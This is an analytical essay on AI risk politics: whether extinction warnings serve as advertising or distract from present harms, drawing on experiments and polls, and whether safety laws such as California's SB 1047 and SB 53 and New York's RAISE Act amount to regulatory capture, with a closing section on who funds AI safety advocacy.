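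In its strongest form, the claim also implies that people with nothing to sell won't give such warnings, but some do. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer such a survey, but far too many of them reported this worry for companies to have invented it. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the industry, and Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by resigning.

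The survey is evidence against the idea that companies made the danger up, but they may still profit from it. Independent researchers may have started the warnings, and companies may repeat them because they have proved useful. The press could add to the benefit by giving a chief executive's fears more space than a professor's.

### What experiments have measured

The direct way to test the third step is to show people the same facts about a model, add a warning of catastrophe for a random half, and ask everyone how capable they think the model is and how much they would pay for it or invest in its maker. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

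Related experiments measured other things. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to make them act, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer in design. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each read material from one of six sources, including AI companies, and only some of the material made AI's risks visible. Zhang measured their trust in AI and fear of it, but not how powerful they thought it was or whether they would buy it.

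In one experiment, 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain watched different videos about AI. Those who saw evidence that AI could displace workers became much less willing to adopt or recommend it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. If warnings worked as advertising, these managers should have become more willing. But job loss is a different danger from human extinction, and the managers may have been protecting their staff or themselves. Saying that AI can replace workers is also a fairly direct way of saying that it is capable, so the result suggests that people can believe a product is powerful and want it less.

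### Selling by accident and selling on purpose

Those who reject the claim that warnings are advertising usually reply that warnings are bad for business, because they invite regulation and make the public hostile. Alexander thinks a plot to advertise AI this way would be "incredibly dumb". Jones, who believes the serious risks are real, adds that repeated predictions of doom have left the public unsure what to believe. If so, each new warning should be less effective, both as advertising and as a warning.

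This reply is strong for the industry as a whole but weaker for a single company. When Anthropic frightens people about AI, the resulting hostility and new rules may affect every developer, while Anthropic gets most of the reputation for caution. A warning can benefit the company that gives it even if it harms the industry overall, which might explain why Altman found Anthropic's marketing so annoying. But some penalties fall on Anthropic alone, such as the withdrawal in June.

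A warning can be profitable without being a sales technique. A locksmith who warns of burglaries will sell more locks, whether he is honest or not. To show that he warns people in order to sell locks, one would have to find that he changes the warning to suit his sales, for instance by not mentioning burglars who can defeat his best lock.

For AI companies, the equivalent evidence would be an internal marketing plan, or a pattern of publicising dangers that make a product look impressive while hiding those that make it look bad. The record so far doesn't clearly show such a pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI publicised dangers that made their models look impressive, such as their skill at finding weaknesses, but they also disclosed break-ins that happened because their own tests were badly contained. Anthropic paid to broadcast the July commercial, so that warning was meant to sell. The warning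 in the prospectus served a legal purpose, because American securities law requires a company to tell investors what could go wrong, and they can sue if it leaves something out.

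## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Even if warnings about extinction don't help sell AI, they could do damage if they draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Critics have made this complaint since at least 2023, and it has three versions.

- **The public:** people who hear about extinction worry less about biased software, false medical advice or lost jobs.
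- **Policymakers:** legislators and regulators spend time on extinction that they would otherwise spend on present harms.
- **Money and researchers:** donors and scientists move from work on present harms to work on extreme ones.

All three claims are hard to test because they are about what would have happened otherwise. Attention to faulty hospital software could double and still be lower than it would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. Talk of extinction could also take attention from subjects unrelated to AI.

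### The critics' case

Some kinds of attention are limited, since a committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on benefit formulas. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that described two ways talk of extinction could draw attention from present harms. According to the editorial, such talk encourages countries to race each other to build AI, which weakens calls for regulation, and it lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion.

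Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote a response to the 2023 pause letter with Emily Bender and two co-authors. They argued that harm from AI comes from what people and companies do with it now, so rules should make companies open about their systems and accountable for the results. On this view, stories about a machine that escapes control use up time and also shift blame from the company to the machine.

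Emily Bender's complaint about the *TIME* article on an "extinction-level threat" shows how talk of extinction might draw attention from present harms in the press. The only dissenter quoted in the article doubted that the government would adopt the report's recommendations, not that the threat was real. Bender objected that the article did not mention the urgent harms people were already suffering, although its author had reported on some of them before.

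Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar argument after the warnings of September 2026. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, she said people were talking about existential risk again while "deprioritizing" present dangers. She gave the example of military AI, saying "these systems are already used to kill people." She thought Silicon Valley was more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, warfare or the environmental cost of data centres.

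The military example is a good one because armies already use AI. But Shoker also considered hacking incidents neglected, and those were a large part of why people were discussing loss of control that autumn. In that case, a present harm and an extreme fear seem to have drawn attention to each other.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best test of the claim about the public is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced by gender and ideology.

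In each study, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. A second group read about AI's immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated various outcomes. "Capability" meant how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be able to cause, a harm. "Likelihood" meant the chance of the harm within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on the average rating.

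| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
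| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by chance, so they applied a correction. An asterisk marks the results that remained significant after the correction.

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and there is no consistent sign that they made people less worried about immediate harm. In Study 2, worry about immediate harm fell by 0.42, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). In Study 3, which repeated the question with more people, it rose slightly. The p-value for that rise implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in Study 2.

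Participants in Study 3 also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. Since extinction would be worse than biased hiring software, some participants may have been rating how seriously they took each danger rather than how bad it would be.

The researchers don't seem to have hoped to vindicate people who fear extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, welcomes the finding but criticizes Hoes for announcing it by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom".

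### Why the experiments can't settle the other versions

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines. By 2024 the control group had presumably already heard plenty about AI and extinction, so the comparison shows the effect of a little more exposure rather than the effect of years of it.

Ratings also don't measure attention. A person can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a legislature has to divide its time between them. The first two studies included ranking questions, which force a choice, but the article bases its test of distraction on the ratings. None of the participants was deciding which bill to debate or which laboratory to fund.

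*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also treats the experiments as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more careful than her article's title, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

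### Polls after the September warnings

The public heard a great deal about extinction in September 2026. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March, which suggests that fear of extinction had not pushed out everyday worries.

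The same poll asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. This result is weaker evidence against the distraction claim than it looks, because a person who fears that someone will use AI to design a plague would also choose "humans".

YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published in late October, found that people in Britain were especially concerned about privacy and trust. After two months of alarming news, people there too were evidently still worried about present harms. None of these polls can show whether those worries would have been stronger without the news.

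### What legislators worked on

American states have passed many laws about present harms. Tech Policy Press's *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) counts 109 new AI laws and 28 on data centres by 1 July. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports nearly 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, of which at least a dozen became law, far more than in any other category. Health care and chatbots were also among the most common subjects of new state AI laws in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025).

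Legislators were also paying more attention to frontier models, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), so both kinds of law were increasing at once. These counts show that states did not drop present harms to work on extinction. But they treat every law as equal, and a single fight like the one over California's SB 1047 can take more of a legislature's time than several chatbot bills.

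Members of Congress have raised both existential and present dangers. At a hearing in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats we face, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. At a House discussion in April 2026, members also asked about faked pornography, federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, the use of AI in the war with Iran, and energy, Newsday reports. By September, growing concern about loss of control was shaping the debate, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A series of real cyber incidents caused this change, so calling it a move from present harms to imaginary ones would be misleading.

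Promises about AI's benefits may have distracted the Senate from present harms more than talk of extinction did. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studied the "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, where ten of the sixteen participants came from industry. It found that broad promises about AI's future benefits were central to the industry's testimony, that senators largely accepted them, and that this pushed current harms aside. These findings are an interpretation of what people said, not a measure of the time spent on each subject.

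The critics have better evidence from Britain. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers. That may explain the summit's agenda, but it doesn't explain why the government later decided that Britain's AI institute would not focus on bias. But the institute's new priorities also included present crimes such as fraud, so extinction was not the only subject that displaced bias.

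*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The paper adds that both sides of this argument tend to overlook people in poorer countries, such as Kenyans who had to deal with organised misinformation before language models existed.

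### Money and researchers

Concern about extinction has attracted money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions more than $600 million for one organisation, the Future of Life Institute. But such sums are evidence of distraction only if donors would otherwise have spent them on bias or labour rights, rather than on something unrelated to AI.

The few grants that are easy to compare suggest that talk of extinction has not drawn money away from work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Two grants from one foundation prove little, though, and the foundation may have decided on the second before extinction was in the news.

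Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis of Google searches, in which interest in AI ethics and algorithmic bias rose after extinction became a popular subject that spring. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell, which fits Shoker's complaint. But ChatGPT had just made people curious about AI in general, so neither change is strong evidence about the effect of extinction talk.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept there may be some trade-offs. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. The paper's main examples, California's laws on deepfakes and President Biden's executive order, show that politicians still dealt with present harms, but politicians might have done more without the talk of extinction.

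There is even less evidence on whether talk of extinction draws researchers away from present harms. About as many conference papers use the vocabulary of safety as use the vocabulary of ethics, but that doesn't show whether anyone changed fields. To find out, somebody would have to follow the same scientists and funders for years.

### Whether alarm spreads to other harms

Fear of extinction might instead make people more worried about AI in general. In Hoes and Gilardi's first study, headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The effect was smaller in Study 3 and not significant after the correction, so any effect is probably slight.

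Polls show some of these worries rising together. YouGov (2025) found that concern about extinction had grown since March 2025 and that slightly more Americans were very concerned about particular effects of AI. Yet fewer people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. According to the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Among people over 30, most of the rise came in the first two years, when ChatGPT appeared and the extinction warnings became famous, and a poll can't separate the effects of the two.

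Politics could also explain part of the pattern. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried about this in 2023. The figure has since risen to 61% for liberals, while for conservatives it is 44%. Both groups could hear the same warnings, so the warnings alone can't explain the difference. Liberals may have come to distrust AI companies for other reasons and become more willing to believe the worst about them.

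Frightening people also has a drawback. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment in which a frightening article increased the share of readers who rated the risk as extremely high from 2% to 9%. But readers found the article less credible, which offset some of the effect.

### The charge in reverse

People who worry about extinction can make the same accusation against their critics. *Big bang, low bar* objects to the *Nature* editorial's demand that people "stop talking" about an AI doomsday and argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. For example, a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths.

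The evidence for this charge is no better. States pass more laws about chatbots than about frontier models, but that could be because chatbots are already widely used and their victims can testify. Nobody has shown that legislators would have prepared for a pandemic or a loss of control if they had ignored chatbots. The effects Hoes and Gilardi report don't support the charge either, because they concern only the headlines about existential risk.

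Even if talk of extinction has clearly drawn attention from present harms, the shift may not be a mistake. Moving some attention to extinction is sensible if its chance is one in 1,000, but wasteful if the chance is practically zero. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* therefore asks for arguments strong enough to justify the political interest they have attracted, and disputes one of the main ones, that advanced AI would seek power. Counting bills or grants can't resolve this disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

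## Whether safety rules favour the companies that ask for them

Fear of AI can also lead to new laws. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford to follow, which would be a form of regulatory capture. Other critics complain that companies use safety work to keep governments from regulating them.

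### How a rule can help the companies it restricts

*Regulatory Capture* (2026) traces the idea to the economist George Stigler, who in 1971 described how an agency can come to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. This can happen without bribery. A change in the rules may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a handful of companies but only a dollar or two to each citizen, so only the companies send lobbyists.

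An agency captured by the industry it regulates may be too lenient. At the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States, officials rubber-stamped inspection reports. A captured agency can also protect established companies by keeping newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airline in 40 years, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026).

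Even a rule that treats all companies alike can favour large ones, because part of the cost of obeying it doesn't depend on a company's size. If tests, lawyers and paperwork cost every AI developer $5 million a year, they would take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue spent on compliance |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% |
| $500 million | 1% |
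| $5 billion | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% |

If each company normally keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, the rule costs the smallest company all of its profit and the largest a thousandth of its profit. The largest company would recover its $5 million if the rule drove away competitors who would otherwise have taken $50 million of its sales, only 0.1% of its revenue. It would come out ahead if they would have taken more.

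In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said a company of Facebook's size had the resources to follow more rules, while compliance "might be harder for a smaller company getting started", according to Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026).

R Street, a free-market think tank, applies the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. The name comes from laws against selling alcohol, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they sold it illegally. In R Street's version, safety advocates are the Baptists and large AI developers are the bootleggers. The advocates can be sincere, and some of the companies may be too, but the resulting law may still raise costs for the large developers' rivals.

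*AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, gives a similar warning. It argues that the field has enormous potential for capture, describes the injustices that captured rules could create, and criticises several proposals for preventing them. This is a good reason to look closely at who wrote a safety law and who is exempt from it, but it doesn't show that companies have captured any particular law.

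### What a size threshold changes

Legislators can avoid much of the problem by exempting small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. California's SB 53 sets thresholds for both models and companies. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

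Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report the results of their risk assessments. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, and report serious safety incidents. A company that trains no model above the computing threshold has none of these duties.

If the full duties cost $5 million a year, the company with $50 million in revenue no longer pays 10% of its revenue. A company just above the $500 million line bears the heaviest burden, about 1% of revenue. That is far too little to explain why a small company would fail, though a growing one might resent owing the full amount as soon as it crosses the line.

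The threshold weakens safety because a start-up with little revenue and billions of dollars from investors could train a dangerous model under the lighter rules. The law states that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks. Small companies aren't completely exempt, though. The computing total includes the original training run and later changes, so a start-up that adapts someone else's very large model might count as a frontier developer, with the lighter duties.

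From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions. That makes it an obvious target for lobbying by companies that want to burden their rivals or escape the rules themselves, though any change needs a vote of the legislature.

### What companies asked for and what they got

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the 2024 California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Their opposition is evidence against the claim that strict rules protect large companies. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said he had mixed feelings about the bill.

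SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, was much weaker. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what disappeared.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Safety measures before training begins | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
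| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It got part of what it asked for, because the final law lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, but not for a developer's other duties.

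The large developers clearly did better under SB 53 than they would have under SB 1047. Small developers also did well, since most are exempt. The law may still put a large newcomer at a slight disadvantage because it requires frameworks that, according to its own text, the major developers had already published voluntarily. The California Legislature's analysis names three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors and no AI company, but the bootleggers and Baptists theory allows for advocacy groups campaigning for a rule that companies profit from. The sponsors' names alone therefore can't rule that theory out.

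New York's RAISE Act was stricter when it passed the legislature. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It applied to any developer that spent more than $100 million on computing, whatever its revenue, so it could have covered the well-funded start-up that California's law treats more lightly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic had supported the act, and in early 2026 the company supported a similar law in Illinois.

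The companies also disagreed about whether states should make such laws. In 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House for a federal law that would override state rules, and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned for one too. Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1, but Anthropic wanted a federal standard for transparency.

A single national law could help small companies more than large ones, because learning the rules of 50 states is a fixed cost that takes up more of a small company's budget. It could also override fairly strict state laws and put weak federal rules, or none, in their place.

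These disputes don't fit the idea that big companies as a group want strict rules. Most fought the strictest bill, and they accepted a law that mostly required what they already did. Altman had also changed his position by 2025, when he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

### Federal testing and Anthropic's withdrawn models

In 2024 Amodei argued that the science of testing was too young for prescriptive laws, but in June 2026 he called for compulsory outside tests and a government power to block releases. Under his plan, either a public agency or private organisations licensed by the government could do the testing. The plan also calls for protection against political favouritism. Anthropic promised substantial money to promote it.

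This proposal would burden Anthropic, because its best models would face the tests first. It could also give Anthropic an advantage if the company helped design tests it already knew how to pass. Private testers might be reluctant to fail one of their few large customers. In the same essay, Amodei supported tighter controls on chip sales to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors regardless of the controls' effect on national security.

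President Trump's executive order of June 2026 was more modest. It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licence requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

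Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models for 19 days, and the companies most likely to benefit were competitors whose models stayed on sale. A captured agency would be unlikely to do this to the company asking most loudly for regulation. Anthropic might still have hoped to benefit from regulation and misjudged what the government would do, so the withdrawal is better evidence about the government's independence from Anthropic than about Anthropic's motives.

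It also shows why Amodei's protection against favouritism matters. An official who can block a release to protect the public can just as easily block one to hurt a company he dislikes. The administration has refused to give details of its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Unless it publishes the tests and the results, outsiders can't tell whether it treats every company alike.

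### The request to slow down together

The accusation of capture grew louder in September 2026, when Amodei suggested that companies might need an exemption from antitrust law to coordinate a slowdown. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had been Trump's "AI czar" until March, told the companies to slow down if they wanted to but to stop asking for permission to "form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

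Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that big business didn't need to capture the rules because it had originated them. Joe Lonsdale, who has money in Anthropic, warned that rules promoted by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. His warning is harder to dismiss as self-interest because he would profit from Anthropic's success.

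The critics have a sound economic argument. Companies that agree to delay new products can save money on research and keep selling their old ones. Antitrust law exists partly to stop such agreements, and companies that meet to discuss safety could easily end up discussing prices or release dates.

But an agreement between two leading companies would also give everyone else time to catch up. It would protect their position only if it also bound their competitors or kept those competitors from training new models. An exemption that covered only talks about safety tests and the length of a pause, with a government official present, would be less useful to a cartel than a general one.

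Sacks replied that the companies at the frontier could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He overlooked the reason Amodei gave for wanting the exemption, which was that such an agreement might be illegal. Each company could also stop on its own, but it would lose business to any rival that continued.

### The fear that rules will end open models

Developers of open models complain specifically that safety rules threaten those models. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people seeking regulatory capture were using dubious studies to scare the public and get open models regulated out of existence. Sacks had accused Anthropic of a similar strategy the month before.

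Safety rules can hurt developers of open models regardless of their size. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but the developer of an open model can't do either once people have downloaded it. Critics of SB 1047 said its shutdown requirement would therefore discourage open releases, although the amended bill applied it only to copies the developer still controlled.

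Testing rules could also be harder on open models. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, but nobody can reverse the release of an open model. A cautious regulator might therefore demand much stronger evidence of safety before approving one. The developer would also have to show that the model stayed safe after other people had removed its safeguards, which may be impossible. The tests cost as much for a free model as for one that earns billions.

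Supporters of testing can reply that an open release should be tested first because nobody can undo it. A high computing threshold would also exempt most open models. SB 53 shows that a safety law can leave open releases legal, since it requires developers to publish information about frontier models but doesn't require a shutdown switch or official approval.

Neither point fully answers the complaint. The open models that compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's best products are large, so a threshold would not exempt them. And an American rule might drive users to Chinese open models, which would mean less safety testing and no benefit to American companies.

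Sacks has also accused Anthropic of trying to suppress open models by other means. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he objected to labelling Chinese models as tainted by stolen intellectual property. He pointed out that American companies, such as the coding tool company Cursor, had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He may be right about Anthropic's motive, but the dispute was over intellectual property, so it is weak evidence about the purpose of safety tests.

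The accusers have commercial interests too. Meta was releasing open models when LeCun made his complaint, and weaker rules would have suited it. LeCun may still be right, just as Amodei may be right about the danger despite Anthropic's sales.

### Using safety to avoid regulation

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes the opposite charge, that companies use technologies meant to protect people as a way to escape regulation. Its framework comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 studied how file-sharing programs such as KaZaA helped people get around copyright law. Wu distinguished avoidance, which reduces the burden of an existing law, from change, which influences what the law will be.

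Yew and Judge's example of avoidance is a 2018 deal between Google and Mastercard. The companies used encryption to find out whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop, without showing each other their customers' personal details. Privacy laws often apply only to data that identifies someone, so a company can argue that encrypted data is exempt. The encryption protected customers from some kinds of exposure, but it also allowed a new way of tracking their shopping.

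Google made a similar argument to the European Union in 2021. It said that privacy technologies such as federated learning, which trains a model on people's own devices, would make it hard to comply with proposed rules on inspecting data. The final AI Act contains no explicit exemption for these technologies. Google also asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the Act and largely succeeded, although the Act still covers high-risk uses.

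AI companies present their model tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Yet when governments proposed binding rules, companies described the science of testing as "nascent", as OpenAI did in 2023 and Amodei did in his 2024 response to SB 1047. Together, these claims favour leaving the companies in charge, although both can be true, since a test may be good enough to guide a company but too crude to decide a court case.

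California's legislators seem to have found this sort of argument persuasive. An earlier version of SB 53 required outside audits but delayed them until 2030 so that the auditing industry, which the California State Assembly's analysis called "nascent", had time to grow. The final law dropped the requirement.

Yew and Judge show through examples that safety work can help a company resist regulation, but they don't measure how often it has changed a law. They also don't claim that the technologies fail to protect people, or that companies always adopt them for a hidden purpose.

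*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which companies can influence or escape regulation, and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common involved shaping public debate and evading existing laws. One of the arguments companies and governments used most often was that regulation stifles innovation, which a company that wanted strict rules to hurt its rivals would have little reason to say. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, and a count from news stories also depends on what reporters choose to cover.

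Critics often call both strategies "capture", but they call for different evidence.

| | Seeking rules to block rivals | Escaping rules |
|---|---|---|
| What the company asks for | Expensive duties with few exemptions for small firms | Delays, exemptions and voluntary standards |
| Who is likely to lose | Smaller competitors and their customers | People whom the rules would have protected |
| What would support the charge | Competitors close or stay out because of the cost | Legislators remove protections after companies object |
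| What would count against it | The company supports exemptions for small firms | The company supports binding rules that limit its own products |

By this standard, OpenAI, Google and Meta's opposition to SB 1047 looks more like an attempt to escape rules than to impose them on others. Anthropic's record is harder to classify because it was wary of SB 1047, then supported laws that required little of it, and now wants binding tests. Amodei says the company waited until the risks were clear enough to regulate properly. A company might also support a mild law to head off a stricter one, which R Street lists among the reasons for capture, but that motive doesn't easily explain why Anthropic then asked for a stricter law.

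### Liability instead of approval

Sacks proposes letting people sue instead. Under product liability, a company that sells a defective product may have to pay the people it injures. Constantin reports that the European Union has chosen to extend strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

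This approach has advantages over an approval system. It needs no agency for companies to capture, and a start-up doesn't have to pay for a licence before it has customers. It could also apply to the faulty hospital alarm, which most frontier AI laws don't cover. Sacks is also right that official approval can weaken people's right to sue. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked many state-law claims against its maker. Amodei doesn't ask for such protection in his June essay, but legislators would have to decide whether to grant it.

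Liability works poorly for the largest disasters. Nobody could sue after one that killed everyone, and even after a smaller one, a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $50 million, a twentieth as much. The developer therefore has too little financial reason to prevent the disaster.

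It can also be difficult to prove who caused the harm. If a criminal modifies an open model and uses it to attack a hospital, a court would have to decide how much to blame the original developer. If it blames the developer heavily, liability could discourage open releases as much as a testing law would. Large companies can also afford better lawyers and more insurance, so liability doesn't remove their advantage over small ones.

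R Street prefers private governance, in which insurers and competing standards bodies set the rules. It cites credit-rating agencies as an example of private firms that provide trustworthy information. Yew and Judge use the same agencies as a warning, because banks paid them to rate the banks' own bonds, which gave the agencies a strong incentive to rate the bonds highly. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor would create the same problem.

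Sacks would accept standards for transparency and audits as long as the auditors had no ties to AI companies, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), relaying Bloomberg in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*. That puts him closer to Amodei than their quarrel suggests, but they still disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release and about who is independent enough to do the audits, since Sacks has questioned the independence of METR.

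## Who pays for AI safety advocacy and for the campaign against it

Sacks's doubts about METR are part of a larger complaint about the donors, research groups and campaigners who warn about AI, whom he calls a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He accuses them of needing the public to stay frightened because their salaries depend on that fear.

Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes a related complaint about who gets the money. Greenwood imagines that when drones appeared, America had ignored its aviation engineers and instead paid new graduates and "oddball drone bloggers" to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones into people.

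### The donors and their shares in AI companies

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long been the largest donor to AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It spent roughly $46 million on AI safety in 2023. Its grants have supported MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which it helped start with $55 million in 2019. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another major donor. The Future of Life Institute received most of its wealth in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, who made his money in cryptocurrency.

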